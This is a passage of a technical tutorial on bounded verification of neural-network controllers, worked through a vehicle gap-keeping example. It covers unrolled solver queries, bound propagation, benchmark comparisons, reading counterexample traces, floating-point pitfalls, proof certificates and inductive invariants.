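In the third copy of the gap example, the upper line gives p₃ ≤ 0.8(g₃ − 1.75) for the first neuron, and the lower line gives q₃ ≥ α(2 − g₃) for the second. Inserting both into the transition, with the obstacle at full speed, yields

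g₄ ≥ g₃ − 0.4(g₃ − 1.75) + 0.25α(2 − g₃) − 0.5

The minimum of the right-hand side is 1.25 when α = 0 and 1.3125, the exact answer, when α = 1. The tool can therefore prove "the gap stays above 1.3 metres" at this depth without a split if it uses α = 1, but not if it uses α = 0. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can search for a good α by gradient descent without risking a false proof.

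A case split helps such a tool only if the bounds take account of the condition behind the split. Suppose the tool declares the first neuron of the third copy active and the second inactive, but still lets g₃ range from 1.75 to 3. The formula 0.5g₃ + 1 − w₃ then has a minimum of 1.375, which is not enough to rule out 1.4. The missing information is that g₃ is at least 2 in this branch. The tool can include it by subtracting a multiple of g₃ − 2, which is never negative here:

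g₄ ≥ 0.5g₃ + 0.5 − β(g₃ − 2), for any β ≥ 0

With β = 0.5, the terms containing g₃ cancel and the bound becomes 1.5, the correct minimum. The tool adjusts β together with α.

Li and colleagues recommend looking for a counterexample first, by following the gradient towards a violation from many starting points. This would work well in the gap example, since a smaller starting gap and a faster obstacle always reduce the fourth gap. If the search finds nothing, the tool computes bounds without splitting the problem, and splits it only if these bounds are inconclusive. A graphics processor (GPU) can bound tens of thousands of subproblems at once. If time runs out before the tool has proved or refuted the property, the result is inconclusive.

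### Choosing the next depth

A larger depth can reveal more violations, but the query takes more computation to solve. Eliyahu and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a small k and increasing it as time and resources permit. In the gap example, the queries at depths 1 to 3 are UNSAT and need no splits, because the bounds determine every phase. The query at depth 4 needs one split and gives the counterexample.

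The early queries add little to the total time if solving time rises steeply with depth. In one aircraft scenario, the fastest method tested by Akintunde and colleagues took 0.6, 2.9, 10.7, 39.6, 145.6 and 797.4 seconds to prove the property for one to six steps. The first five proofs together took about 199 seconds, a quarter of the time the sixth took. If the sixth had not finished, the engineer would still have had a proof for five steps.

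The engineer can also use either one query that checks for a bad state anywhere in the run or a separate query for each position. The combined query adds up to k alternatives for the solver to check, although bounds may rule out most of them, as they do in the gap example. Separate queries are simpler and can run in parallel.

If the engineer raises the depth one step at a time, each new query only has to test the last state, because earlier UNSAT answers have already ruled out violations in the others. The query can also assert that those earlier states are safe, which may narrow the search.

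The bounds on g₂ and g₃ also carry over from depth 3 to depth 4, because they follow from the initial set and the transition relation. Conclusions that depend on the negated property do not carry over. For example, at depth 3 the solver may have assumed that g₃ is at most 1.4 and derived limits on g₂ from that. Those limits could wrongly exclude a run whose first bad state is the fourth.

A timeout does not show whether a violation exists. Trying a greater depth may still be worthwhile, since finding a violation is often much faster than proving that none exists. The deeper query must then test its last state and every state that the unfinished query would have covered.

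### Dividing the search among several processors

In the aircraft study, Akintunde and colleagues compared a single large query with many small ones. A collision-avoidance system advises a pilot once per second, and the model allows the pilot three possible accelerations in response. There are thus 3ᵏ sequences of accelerations for k steps, or 729 for six. (Their k counts steps, so six steps correspond to seven states.)

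The single mixed-integer program lets the solver choose the accelerations. The alternative is a separate program for each fixed sequence of accelerations. The researchers solved these programs either one after another or with eight worker processes, stopping as soon as one program yielded a violation. Each method had a two-hour limit per query. The table shows some of the results for two initial rates of descent.

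| Steps | Descent (ft/s) | Result | Single program | One after another | Eight workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19.5 | No violation | 23.3 s | 26.1 s | 10.7 s |
| 4 | 19.5 | No violation | Timeout | 109.9 s | 39.6 s |
| 6 | 19.5 | No violation | Timeout | 2,174 s | 797.4 s |
| 4 | 28.5 | Violation | 30.0 s | 1.4 s | 2.6 s |
| 5 | 28.5 | Violation | 751.1 s | 2.2 s | 3.8 s |

At six steps, the single program has 22,116 constraints and the largest of the separate programs has 21,198, so size alone does not explain why the single program is so much slower. A more likely reason is that fixing the accelerations narrows the possible states at every step, which settles more phases in advance.

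Eight workers cut the time for the longest proof by a factor of about 2.7. They brought no advantage when there was a violation, because the first program in the sequence already contained one. This was partly luck, since checking the programs one at a time could have taken much longer in a different order.

In the gap example, the engineer could divide the range of w into intervals that cover it completely, since fixing w at a few values would leave out real runs. Another option is to divide the initial set. If the run starts at 5 to 6 metres, the third gap is at least 2 metres, all phases are settled, and the fourth gap is at least 1.5 metres. Only the runs that start at 4 to 5 metres then need a case split.

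### Carrying the reachable states forward

Even if bounds carry over, a query at depth k still describes the whole run from the beginning. In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) avoid this repetition by computing the exact set of states the system can reach after each step and starting the next step from that set.

Their method divides the state space into regions where the network is a single linear function. If the environment is linear too, each region has one linear formula for the next state. The method cuts the current set of states along the region boundaries, applies the matching formula to the corners of every piece, and checks whether any resulting piece overlaps the bad states.

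If the obstacle in the gap example always moves at full speed, the next gap is 0.5g + 0.5 when the current gap g is above 2 metres and 0.75g when it is below. A starting range of 4 to 6 metres becomes 2.5 to 3.5, then 1.75 to 2.25. That range crosses the boundary at 2, so the method splits it there. The lower piece becomes 1.3125 to 1.5, and the upper piece becomes 1.5 to 1.625. The method calculates the fifth gap from these two new ranges and no longer needs the first three states.

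Sotoudeh and Thakur compared this method with Reluplex on controllers for a pendulum, a quadcopter and a satellite. Each system has two state variables and a linear environment model. The pendulum controller has to keep an inverted pendulum upright. The pendulum's angle and angular velocity both start between −0.35 and 0.35 and must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. Reluplex received a new query for every additional step and could not reuse its earlier work. Each method had one hour per controller.

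| Controller | Steps with reachable sets | Steps with Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 51, where it found a counterexample | 2 |
| Quadcopter | 25 | 6 |
| Satellite | 13 | 4 |

The search on the pendulum took about 30 minutes, and the first violation came only after 50 steps without one. Akintunde and colleagues justify bounded checks partly by the experience that faults often appear within a few steps, but a very shallow check would have missed this violation, so relying on such checks is risky.

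The results don't show that reachable sets are better in general. The implementation handles only two-dimensional regions, whereas Aurora has 30 inputs. Each state in these models has exactly one successor, so there is no disturbance to account for. Reluplex was also at a disadvantage because it started over at each depth, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference would remain if it could reuse bounds.

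Sotoudeh and Thakur simplified the problem for both methods by removing starting states from which the system was certain to return to the initial set after one step. This hides no violations, because any violation that a run from such a state reaches later also occurs, one step sooner, in a run that starts at its second state.

### Branch-and-bound over the whole unrolled system

whiRL treats its solver, Marabou, as a replaceable component, so it can benefit from progress in single-network verification. But the environment also has to fit into the solver's constraints. In many control problems it contains products and trigonometric functions, such as a vehicle's speed multiplied by the cosine of its heading.

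OvertPoly, a solver from Stanford, evaluates such functions on a grid and encloses them between piecewise-linear surfaces. It then encodes all steps as one mixed-integer program. Some binary variables select a piece of the enclosure, and others select the phases of the controller's ReLUs. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) introduces CLIPPER, a tool that uses the same grid-based enclosures but replaces the mixed-integer program with linear bound propagation on a GPU.

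CLIPPER represents the controller copies and the dynamics of all steps as one graph. By default, it computes a box around the reachable states after each step and starts the next step from that box. This is fast but loses the relationships between state variables.

The vehicle whose motor responds one step late shows the effect. Its state consists of the gap and the pending action. If the gap starts between 4 and 6 metres and the pending action is zero, then after one step the gap is between 3.5 and 6 metres and the pending advance is between 1 and 2 metres. A box allows every combination of these values, so it gives a range of 1 to 5 metres for the gap after the second step. The actual range is 2 to 4 metres, because larger advances go with larger starting gaps.

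If the boxes are too loose to prove the property, CLIPPER computes linear bounds across several steps in terms of the starting state and the disturbances, which preserves these relationships. It can also split the problem on a neuron's phase or on the value of a state variable at any step. In the gap example, splitting the third state at 2 metres would fix the phases of both neurons in the third copy.

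Splitting intermediate states gives tighter results than splitting only the initial set. With 96 subproblems in each case, the final set of states was 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller on two benchmarks. The computation took 15 to 25 percent longer.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on the 12 problems of a 2025 verification competition for neural-network controllers. The table also gives times for OvertPoly, OVERTVerify (a related solver) and CORA (a reachability tool from control engineering).

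| Problem | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER (s) | OvertPoly (s) | OVERTVerify (s) | CORA (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 111.0 | 60.4 |
| Cart with rotating actuator 1 | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 562.0 | 984.0 | 2.0 |
| Cart with rotating actuator 2* | 4 | 10 | 0.3 | Unsupported | Unsupported | 17.3 |
| Cart with rotating actuator 3* | 4 | 10 | 0.1 | Unsupported | Unsupported | 1.4 |
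| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 3,941.0 | 16,348.0 | 13.3 |
| Pendulum* | 2 | 20 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Airplane* | 12 | 20 | 14.6 | Unsupported | Unsupported | Failed |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | Unsupported | Unsupported | Failed |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Failed | Unsupported | Unsupported | Failed |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Failed | Unsupported | Unsupported | Failed |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | Unsupported | Unsupported | 265.1 |
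| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | Unsupported | Unsupported | 7.4 |

In the problems marked with an asterisk, the requirement is false, and the time is for computing the reachable sets. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true requirements. Its results on the quadrotor and spacecraft problems were inconclusive, which does not indicate that those controllers are unsafe. The researchers approximated the systems' continuous motion in discrete steps, and the proofs apply to these approximations.

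OvertPoly and OVERTVerify support only four of the problems. Seven of the others have controllers with sigmoid or hyperbolic-tangent functions, which the tools' encoding cannot represent exactly, and the encoding of the airplane problem is too large. On the four they support, CLIPPER was from 3.5 to more than 1,000 times faster.

CORA was faster on the unicycle and both navigation problems. In these problems, the set of reachable states rotates as the vehicle turns. CLIPPER encloses this set poorly because the sides of its boxes stay parallel to the axes, while CORA uses more flexible shapes.

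CLIPPER did not split on a neuron in any of these problems. Most of the uncertainty came from the approximation of the dynamics, and in the unicycle problem the initial bounds left only 7 of the controller's 500 neurons undecided. The exponential number of phase patterns was therefore not the main obstacle on these benchmarks. But their controllers are small, so the result may not extend to larger ones.

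An emergency-braking system with a camera is a harder test. The verification model replaces the camera with a neural network that generates images, so each step passes through both this network and the controller. An earlier study divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, but could unroll at most three steps and left 3,868 cells undecided.

CLIPPER proved 1,116 of these cells safe and left 2,752 open. Part of its method did not involve the neural networks, because some vehicles are slow enough and far enough away to stop even if the controller never brakes. Akinwande and colleagues expect that the tool will also have to split on the controller's neurons to settle the remaining cells.

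## Reading a counterexample trace

A SAT answer includes a value for every variable in the query. For the gap query at depth 4, that is 16 numbers. The engineer has to turn these numbers into a run, confirm that the real agent would behave that way, and work out what went wrong.

### The replay procedure

1. Read the state, the action and the environment's choices for each step from the assignment, and stop at the first bad state.
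2. Run the deployed policy network on each recorded state and compare its action with the one in the assignment.
3. Check that the first state belongs to the initial set, that each later state can follow the one before it, and that the last state violates the requirement as people originally worded it.
4. Start the simulator in the first state, impose the recorded environment choices, and let the agent choose its own actions.
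5. Look for steps at which a different action would have avoided the violation.

If the assignment has no variable for the disturbance, as in the version of the gap query with two inequalities per transition, the engineer can compute it as w = g − u − g′. A simulator that normally draws disturbances at random needs a way to accept these values.

Step 2 tests each decision separately, so a rounding difference in one action does not affect the next comparison. In step 4, such differences carry over. In the gap example they shrink, because each transition reduces an error in the gap by a quarter or a half. In an unstable system such as an inverted pendulum, they can grow until the replayed run no longer resembles the trace.

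If the mismatch in step 2 is too large to be rounding error, the query and the deployed agent contain different networks, perhaps because the query leaves out the input scaling or because the researchers replaced an activation function. If step 3 finds a transition that the query's own relation forbids, the fault is probably in the solver or the encoding. When a trace passes the first three steps but fails in the simulator, the relation usually allows something that the environment cannot do. But the simulator is also a model and may itself be wrong.

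### The gap trace step by step

For the property "the gap stays above 1.4 metres", the trace at depth 4 has gaps of 4, 2.5, 1.75 and 1.3125 metres. The last column below shows how small the action would have had to be to keep the fourth gap above 1.4 metres, with the same disturbances and the network choosing all the other actions.

| State | Gap g | h₁ | h₂ | Action u | Disturbance w | Next gap | Violation avoided if |
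|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | u < 0.767 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.75 | u < 0.133 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.0625 | 0.5 | 1.3125 | u < −0.15 |
| 4 | 1.3125 | | | | | | |

The vehicle could have prevented the violation at the first decision by advancing 0.75 metres instead of 1, which would have made the gaps 4, 2.75, 1.875 and about 1.406. The third decision was the last chance to prevent it and needed the smallest correction, less than 9 centimetres.

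None of these corrections lasts. After the shorter first advance, the fifth gap is about 1.05 metres. Even a reversal of half a metre, the largest the network ever makes, cancels the obstacle's movement for only one step and delays the violation by one state. The fault therefore lies in how the vehicle responds to small gaps in general, not in any single decision.

In the last column, we assume that the obstacle moves the same way whatever the vehicle does. The assumption is harmless here because full speed is the obstacle's worst behaviour in every case. If the environment could react to the changed action, the engineer would have to show that the new action works against every reaction.

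### Policy, disturbance or property

The disturbance is 0.5, its maximum, in all three steps. A solver may stop at any satisfying assignment, so it could also return a milder trace such as 4, 2.6, 1.8, 1.35, in which the obstacle first moves only 0.4 metres. How mild a trace can be follows from the formula for the fourth gap. A run violates the property within four states exactly when

0.1875(g₁ − 4) + 0.375(0.5 − w₁) + 0.75(0.5 − w₂) + (0.5 − w₃) ≤ 0.0875

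Each term is how much one departure from the worst case enlarges the fourth gap, and 0.0875 is how far the worst case is from meeting the limit. For example, the obstacle's last movement must be at least 0.4125 metres.

Such an obstacle is realistic if it rolls towards the vehicle at constant speed, which would easily produce three large movements in a row, but not if it lurches forward and then pauses. If the true limit is 0.45 metres per step, the smallest fourth gap is about 1.419 metres and the query at depth 4 becomes UNSAT, but at depth 5 the gap can fall to about 1.11 metres. The property holds at every depth only if the obstacle moves at most 0.15 metres per step, because that is how far the vehicle reverses at a gap of 1.4 metres.

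The limit of 1.4 metres may be arbitrary. Lowering it to 1.3 metres removes the violation at depth 4, but the fifth gap can be as small as 0.984 metres. An obstacle at full speed keeps reducing the gap by a quarter, so the gap eventually falls below any positive limit.

If the obstacle really can keep up its speed, the remaining explanation for the counterexample is the policy. When the gap is below 2 metres, the network reverses by only a quarter of the shortfall, so it matches the obstacle's full speed only when the gap is zero. If it reversed by the whole shortfall, the next gap would be 2 − w, and no run would have a gap below 1.5 metres.

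Editing one weight like this can't correct a large trained network. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest training for longer or on more data, adding the counterexamples to the training data, or writing a rule that overrides the network in the situations the traces reveal. They also suspect that Pensieve's heavy penalty for interrupted playback explains one of its failures, so the reward may need changing too. Yang and colleagues criticise training methods that learn from one counterexample at a time, because finding each one takes a slow verification run. In the gap example, training on the state g = 1.75 might teach the vehicle to reverse harder there but change little at g = 1.5. Retraining also produces a different network, so the engineer has to solve the queries again.

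### Spurious traces and their repair

If the modeller lets w range up to 1 instead of 0.5, the solver may return the spurious trace 4, 2, 1 at depth 3:

| State | Gap g | Action u | Disturbance needed | Possible in the real system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 1 | | | |

Both transitions satisfy the widened relation, so a check against the query would pass them. The simulator rejects the first one because its obstacle cannot close the gap from 4 metres to 2 in one transition. To detect spurious traces, the engineer has to check the transitions against something more precise than the widened relation.

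The trace is spurious, so it doesn't show whether the property holds. Once the modeller restores the limit of 0.5, the query at depth 3 becomes UNSAT, and the query at depth 4 returns the real violation. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement is the general method of refining a model after each spurious trace and solving again.

The refinement should exclude the cause of the error, so that it removes a whole family of traces. If the modeller forbade only the transition from 4 to 2, the solver could return one from 4 to 2.001, then another slightly different one, and so on without end. The limit on the obstacle's speed removes all these traces at once.

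A repair can also remove real behaviour. Suppose the modeller limits the obstacle to 0.4 metres per step because it never moved further than that in a log. The obstacle may move further outside the recorded period, but under this limit the smallest fourth gap is 1.525 metres, so the query at depth 4 is UNSAT and the check misses the real violation.

This mistake is tempting because each tightening removes traces and the work ends when none are left. A constraint should therefore rest on a fact independent of the property, such as the top speed of the obstacle's motor. The modeller can also rerun the tests with recorded simulator runs, although those may not include the extreme cases.

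### Violations that come from rounding

The property "the gap stays above 0 metres" is true in the gap example at every depth. The smallest possible gap from the third state onward is

gₙ = 1.75 × 0.75ⁿ⁻³

The gap keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. It is about 1.32 × 10⁻⁶ at state 52 and 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ at state 53. A solver that tolerates an error of 10⁻⁶ in each constraint, like the mixed-integer solver in the aircraft study by Akintunde and colleagues, may accept the gap at state 53 as "at most 0" and report a violation.

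The false violation can appear even earlier, because the tolerance applies to every constraint. If every transition makes the gap one millionth too small, the errors add up to almost four millionths, and the solver may return SAT at depth 48. Replaying the run in exact fractions shows that the violation is false, because the gap at state 53 is 7/4 × (3/4)⁵⁰, which is positive.

The false alarm is still useful, because a property that holds by less than a thousandth of a millimetre offers no protection in practice. If the property required a gap of more than 1 centimetre, state 21 would be a real violation.

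Replaying a trace in ordinary computer arithmetic introduces its own rounding. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point format, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation. The result can therefore depend on the precision and the order of the operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision.

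The same thing can happen in the gap network. In single precision, 2 − g rounds to exactly 2 when the gap g is below about 6 × 10⁻⁸ metres. The vehicle then reverses by exactly half a metre and the gap stops shrinking, which never happens in the real-valued model.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. The organisers scored the tools twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Five of the seven tools received credit for fewer UNSAT answers with the tolerance, presumably because it admitted counterexamples that contradicted those answers.

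Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that relaxing the constraints by a tolerance can turn an UNSAT problem into a SAT one, so that two contradictory answers both look correct. Under the new rules, the inputs of a counterexample must satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then compute the outputs with a fixed version of the software. If the outputs meet the specification only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count as evidence against another tool's UNSAT answer.

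This is a sensible example to follow when checking traces from unrolled queries. The engineer can require the starting state and the environment's choices to lie exactly within their limits, compute everything else with the deployed software, and separately classify violations that depend on the last few digits.

### Errors that leave no trace

Rounding can also cause the solver to miss a violation and return a false UNSAT answer. This is more dangerous than a false SAT answer because there is no counterexample trace to replay.

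Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such cases systematically. They darkened an image until a verifier could only just prove that no small change to it would alter the network's classification. Then they took the changed image that came closest to altering the classification and added tiny random perturbations until rounding error changed the result. This produced images that the deployed network misclassified even though the verifier had ruled them out. They treated five common implementations of the same network separately because each one rounds differently.

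Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations and change their behaviour in response. All the verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the verifier would still examine the real-valued network and not the program that runs.

One could verify the floating-point program directly, but this takes a lot of computation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares general software verifiers on 912 tasks. Without special models of the mathematical library functions, ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct verdicts and 121 wrong ones.

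In the 2026 network verifier competition, the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and gave one incorrect result, while NeuralSAT solved 2,637 and gave 94 incorrect results. The error counts include SAT answers without a valid counterexample. They may be too low, because the organisers usually don't know the true answer and can refute an UNSAT result only if another tool finds a counterexample.

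### Proofs that another program can check

A solver can support an UNSAT answer with a proof that a separate, simpler program checks. For linear constraints, such a proof is a list of multipliers. If the constraints have no solution, Farkas' lemma guarantees that one can multiply them by suitable multipliers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction.

The property "the gap stays above 1.3 metres" at depth 4 illustrates this. In the branch where the third gap is at most 2 metres, the transitions and their multipliers are:

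| Equation | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| g₂ = 0.5g₁ + 1 − w₁ | 3/8 |
| g₃ = 0.5g₂ + 1 − w₂ | 3/4 |
| g₄ = 0.75g₃ + 0.5 − w₃ | 1 |

In the sum, g₂ and g₃ cancel, which leaves g₄ in terms of the starting gap and the disturbances. The bounds on these variables make g₄ at least 1.3125, which contradicts g₄ ≤ 1.3. In the other branch, the last transition alone gives g₄ ≥ 1.5. The checker only has to multiply and add fractions and confirm that the branches cover every case. The check doesn't depend on how the solver found the multipliers.

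*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes adding proofs of UNSAT results to Marabou, the solver behind whiRL. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, Marabou returned UNSAT for 113 queries, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million final branches. Proof checking failed on 77 of these branches, spread over 16 queries. The SMT solver cvc5 re-solved each of the 77 in under 20 seconds and confirmed that all were UNSAT, so Marabou's answers were right even where its proofs were faulty.

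*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that the first checker also used floating-point arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement that avoids floating-point error and has a formally verified core procedure.

The verifier PICID combines Marabou with a modern SAT solver and writes its proofs in a standard format. An independent checker then verifies them using arbitrary-precision arithmetic. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) report in *PICID* that more than 99 percent of the proofs passed. PICID gave one wrong answer, and the proof check narrowed down the steps that could have caused it. The proofs don't cover preprocessing, which simplifies the query before the search begins, so an error there could go unnoticed.

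*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) extends z3, a general SMT solver, to write a certificate with each UNSAT answer, including one rational multiplier per inequality. If z3 cannot yet justify a step, it leaves an explicit hole in the certificate, which always fails the check. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a common format that would let users check results from any solver without trusting the solver.

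Proof size is the main obstacle for unrolled queries. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a proof grows with the number of case splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. Unrolling for k steps multiplies the number of neurons by k. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory UNSAT proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

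### How probable a trace is

The transition relation contains no probabilities, so estimating how often a violation would occur requires assumptions that were not part of the query. Three different assumptions about the obstacle give very different frequencies for violations of the 1.4-metre limit within four states. In each case, the starting gap is uniformly distributed between 4 and 6 metres.

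| Behaviour of the obstacle | Share of runs that violate the property |
|---|---|
| A new random movement from 0 to 0.5 metres in each step | About 1 in 5,400 |
| One random speed, constant throughout the run | About 1 in 100 |
| Always full speed | About 1 in 4 |

Under the first assumption, a thousand random simulations would miss the violation 83 percent of the time. That is a good reason to use a solver, but it doesn't reliably indicate how urgently the fault needs fixing. To judge the urgency, the engineer has to simulate many runs around the trace, using realistic data about the environment.

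### Asking for other traces

The solver stops at the first assignment that satisfies the query, so the trace it returns may be one of many. To get another, the engineer adds a constraint that excludes the first and runs the solver again. Excluding only the exact values is useless when the variables are continuous, because the solver could replace a trace that starts at 4 metres with one that starts at 4.0001 metres and otherwise looks the same.

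It is better to exclude a region. In the first gap trace, all three movements of the obstacle exceed 0.45 metres. The constraint

w₁ ≤ 0.45 ∨ w₂ ≤ 0.45 ∨ w₃ ≤ 0.45

forces at least one slower movement, and the milder trace 4, 2.6, 1.8, 1.35 satisfies it. Replacing each "or" with "and" makes the query UNSAT, which proves that every violation at this depth includes a movement of more than 0.45 metres. Requiring the third gap to be at least 2 metres also gives UNSAT, so in every violation the vehicle is already reversing in the third state.

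For an agent with discrete actions, the engineer can exclude the trace's sequence of actions from the search. The next trace must then contain a different sequence, and the search eventually ends because there are only finitely many sequences.

Raising the depth one step at a time yields a shortest trace. An engineer who started with a large depth first cuts the trace at its first bad state. For example, if a query at depth 10 returns a run whose first bad state is the seventh, the engineer next tries depth 6 and keeps lowering the depth until the answer is UNSAT. This downward search works if every state has a successor.

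A shortest trace is the easiest to read but often relies on the most extreme environment. In the gap example, an obstacle with constant speed has to move at least 0.459 metres per step to cause a violation by the fourth state, 0.340 metres by the fifth, and 0.271 metres by the sixth. Longer traces may therefore describe more ordinary situations.

A mixed-integer solver can also search for the least extreme trace of a given length. Minimising the obstacle's total movement at depth 4 gives gaps of 4, 2.733, 1.867 and 1.4 metres, with a first movement of only 0.267 metres. This trace ends exactly on the limit, where rounding could change the verdict, so it is safer to require a fourth gap slightly below 1.4 metres.

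### Whether neighbouring starts also fail

A violation that occurs from only one starting state matters less than one that occurs from a range of them. To test a range, the engineer can fix the disturbances from the trace, let the starting state vary, and ask the solver for a run that satisfies the property. For starts from 4 to 4.4 metres and an obstacle at full speed, this query is UNSAT at depth 4, so every start in the range leads to a violation.

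A binary search can find the upper end of the range by checking whether any violation starts at a gap of c or more for different values of c. The tool by Yang and colleagues speeds up this kind of search by using the values in each counterexample. In a search between 4 and 6 metres, the queries for c = 5 and c = 4.5 are UNSAT, and the query for c = 4.25 is SAT. If the trace for c = 4.25 starts at 4.4 metres, the search can use 4.4 instead of 4.25 as its new lower bound. The search converges on about 4.467 metres.

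This boundary applies only to depth 4. With one more state, even a run that starts at 6 metres can violate the property. Its gaps are 6, 3.5, 2.25, 1.625 and about 1.22 metres.

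## What it means when no counterexample is found

An UNSAT answer comes without a trace, so the engineer has to read its meaning from the query itself. For a safety property at depth k, UNSAT means that

∀ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ⇒ ¬B(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(xₖ)

An UNSAT answer means that no run of the model that starts in the initial set violates the property within its first k states. If some states have no successor, this conclusion also requires UNSAT answers at the smaller depths. In the gap example, the result covers infinitely many starting gaps and obstacle movements, more than any number of simulations could check. It does not cover states after the kth, runs that start outside the initial set, or behavior of the real system that the model does not allow.

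### When the solver runs out of time

When the solver times out at a given depth, it has neither found a violation there nor ruled one out, but UNSAT answers at smaller depths remain valid. Eliyahu and colleagues checked whether the congestion controller Aurora eventually lowers its sending rate if heavy packet loss persists. The solver found no violations up to depth 8, with queries taking seconds up to depth 3, minutes at depths 4 to 6 and hours at depths 7 and 8. At depths 9 and 10, it had no answer after 24 hours, so the result holds only up to depth 8.

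A timeout isn't reliable evidence of safety. Solvers often find violations faster than they complete proofs, but finding a violation can also exceed the time limit. In the aircraft study by Akintunde and colleagues, the single large program reached its two-hour limit on nine queries, and the faster methods found no violation in any of them. But the same program took 25 times as long to find a violation at five steps as at four. If the time grew by that factor again, finding one at six steps would take more than five hours, so that query would also time out.

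### Two properties with the same answers

The vehicle's smallest possible gap shrinks by a quarter with every state after the third but never reaches zero. It is about 0.0132 metres at state 20 and 0.0099 metres at state 21. The query for the property "the gap stays above 0.01 metres" is therefore UNSAT at every depth up to 20 and SAT at depth 21, while the query for "the gap stays above 0 metres" is UNSAT at every depth.

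An engineer who stops at depth 20 has twenty UNSAT answers for each property and cannot tell from them that one property is false. Continuing to depth 1,000 would expose the false one, but no depth is enough to prove the other, "above 0", because the search does not rule out a violation in a later state.

A mixed-integer solver can compute the smallest gap at each depth, which is more informative than knowing only whether a counterexample exists. An engineer who sees the gap shrink by a quarter with each increase in depth will expect trouble at 0.01 metres. If the obstacle could move only 0.15 metres per step, the smallest gap would level off towards 1.4 metres. Neither pattern is a proof, but both help the engineer decide whether to search deeper or look for another kind of proof.

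### A proof from a single step

For "above 0" there is a short proof that does not unroll the system at all. Take any gap g above 0, whether or not a run can reach it. The next gap g′ depends on which neuron is active:

- If g is at most 2, then g′ = 0.75g + 0.5 − w, which is at least 0.75g.
- If g is at least 2, then g′ = 0.5g + 1 − w, which is at least 0.5g + 0.5.

Both lower bounds are positive. Every run starts with a gap of at least 4 metres, so its second gap is positive, which makes its third gap positive, and so on forever. The condition g > 0 is an inductive invariant, meaning it holds in every initial state and every transition preserves it.

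A solver can check the main step with one copy of the network. The query is whether a gap g > 0 can have a successor g′ ≤ 0, and the answer is UNSAT. A mixed-integer solver that replaces g > 0 with g ≥ 0 would return SAT, because at a gap of exactly 0 the vehicle reverses by half a metre, the obstacle can advance by half a metre, and the gap stays at 0. Requiring a small positive margin c doesn't help, because the next gap after c can always be smaller than c.

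If the obstacle moves at most 0.15 metres per step, the engineer could prove more robustly that the gap stays above 1.3 metres. From any gap above 1.3 metres, the next gap is at least 0.75 × 1.3 + 0.35 = 1.325 metres, which leaves a margin of 2.5 centimetres, far more than any rounding error.

Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, use the same pattern for a neural network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys if too much accumulates in the blood. The one-step property is that whenever the concentration is within the safe limit, the next dose adds no more than the remaining margin, even at its peak. They check this property with Marabou, then use Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove by induction on the number of doses that the concentration never exceeds the limit. The nonlinear equations for the drug's absorption and elimination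 stay in the Rocq proof, so Marabou only has to handle linear constraints.

The guarantee has no time bound, but it depends on a model of the patient. Sirman and colleagues treat the body as a single compartment and assume that each dose has peaked before the patient receives the next. They trained the network on examples of dosing decisions instead of by reinforcement learning, which does not affect the proof.

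One-step proofs can't always replace bounded search, because they require finding a suitable invariant. The property itself often doesn't work as the invariant, since a good state that no run reaches may have a bad successor. Amir and colleagues note that finding useful invariants is undecidable in general.

### Which requirements a bounded search can settle

Whether UNSAT amounts to a full proof depends on how long the requirement applies.

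| Requirement | What refutes it | What proves it |
|---|---|---|
| An endless run never reaches a bad state | A trace that reaches a bad state | No number of UNSAT answers from bounded search alone |
| An episode of at most n states contains no bad state | A trace that reaches a bad state | UNSAT at every depth up to n |
| A good state occurs within n transitions | A run of n + 1 states, none of them good | UNSAT at depth n + 1 |
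| A good state occurs eventually | A loop without a good state | No UNSAT answer to a loop query, but UNSAT for some deadline is enough |

If the vehicle's trip always ended after 20 states, the same twenty answers would prove that "above 0.01" holds, because the requirement would not cover the violation at state 21.

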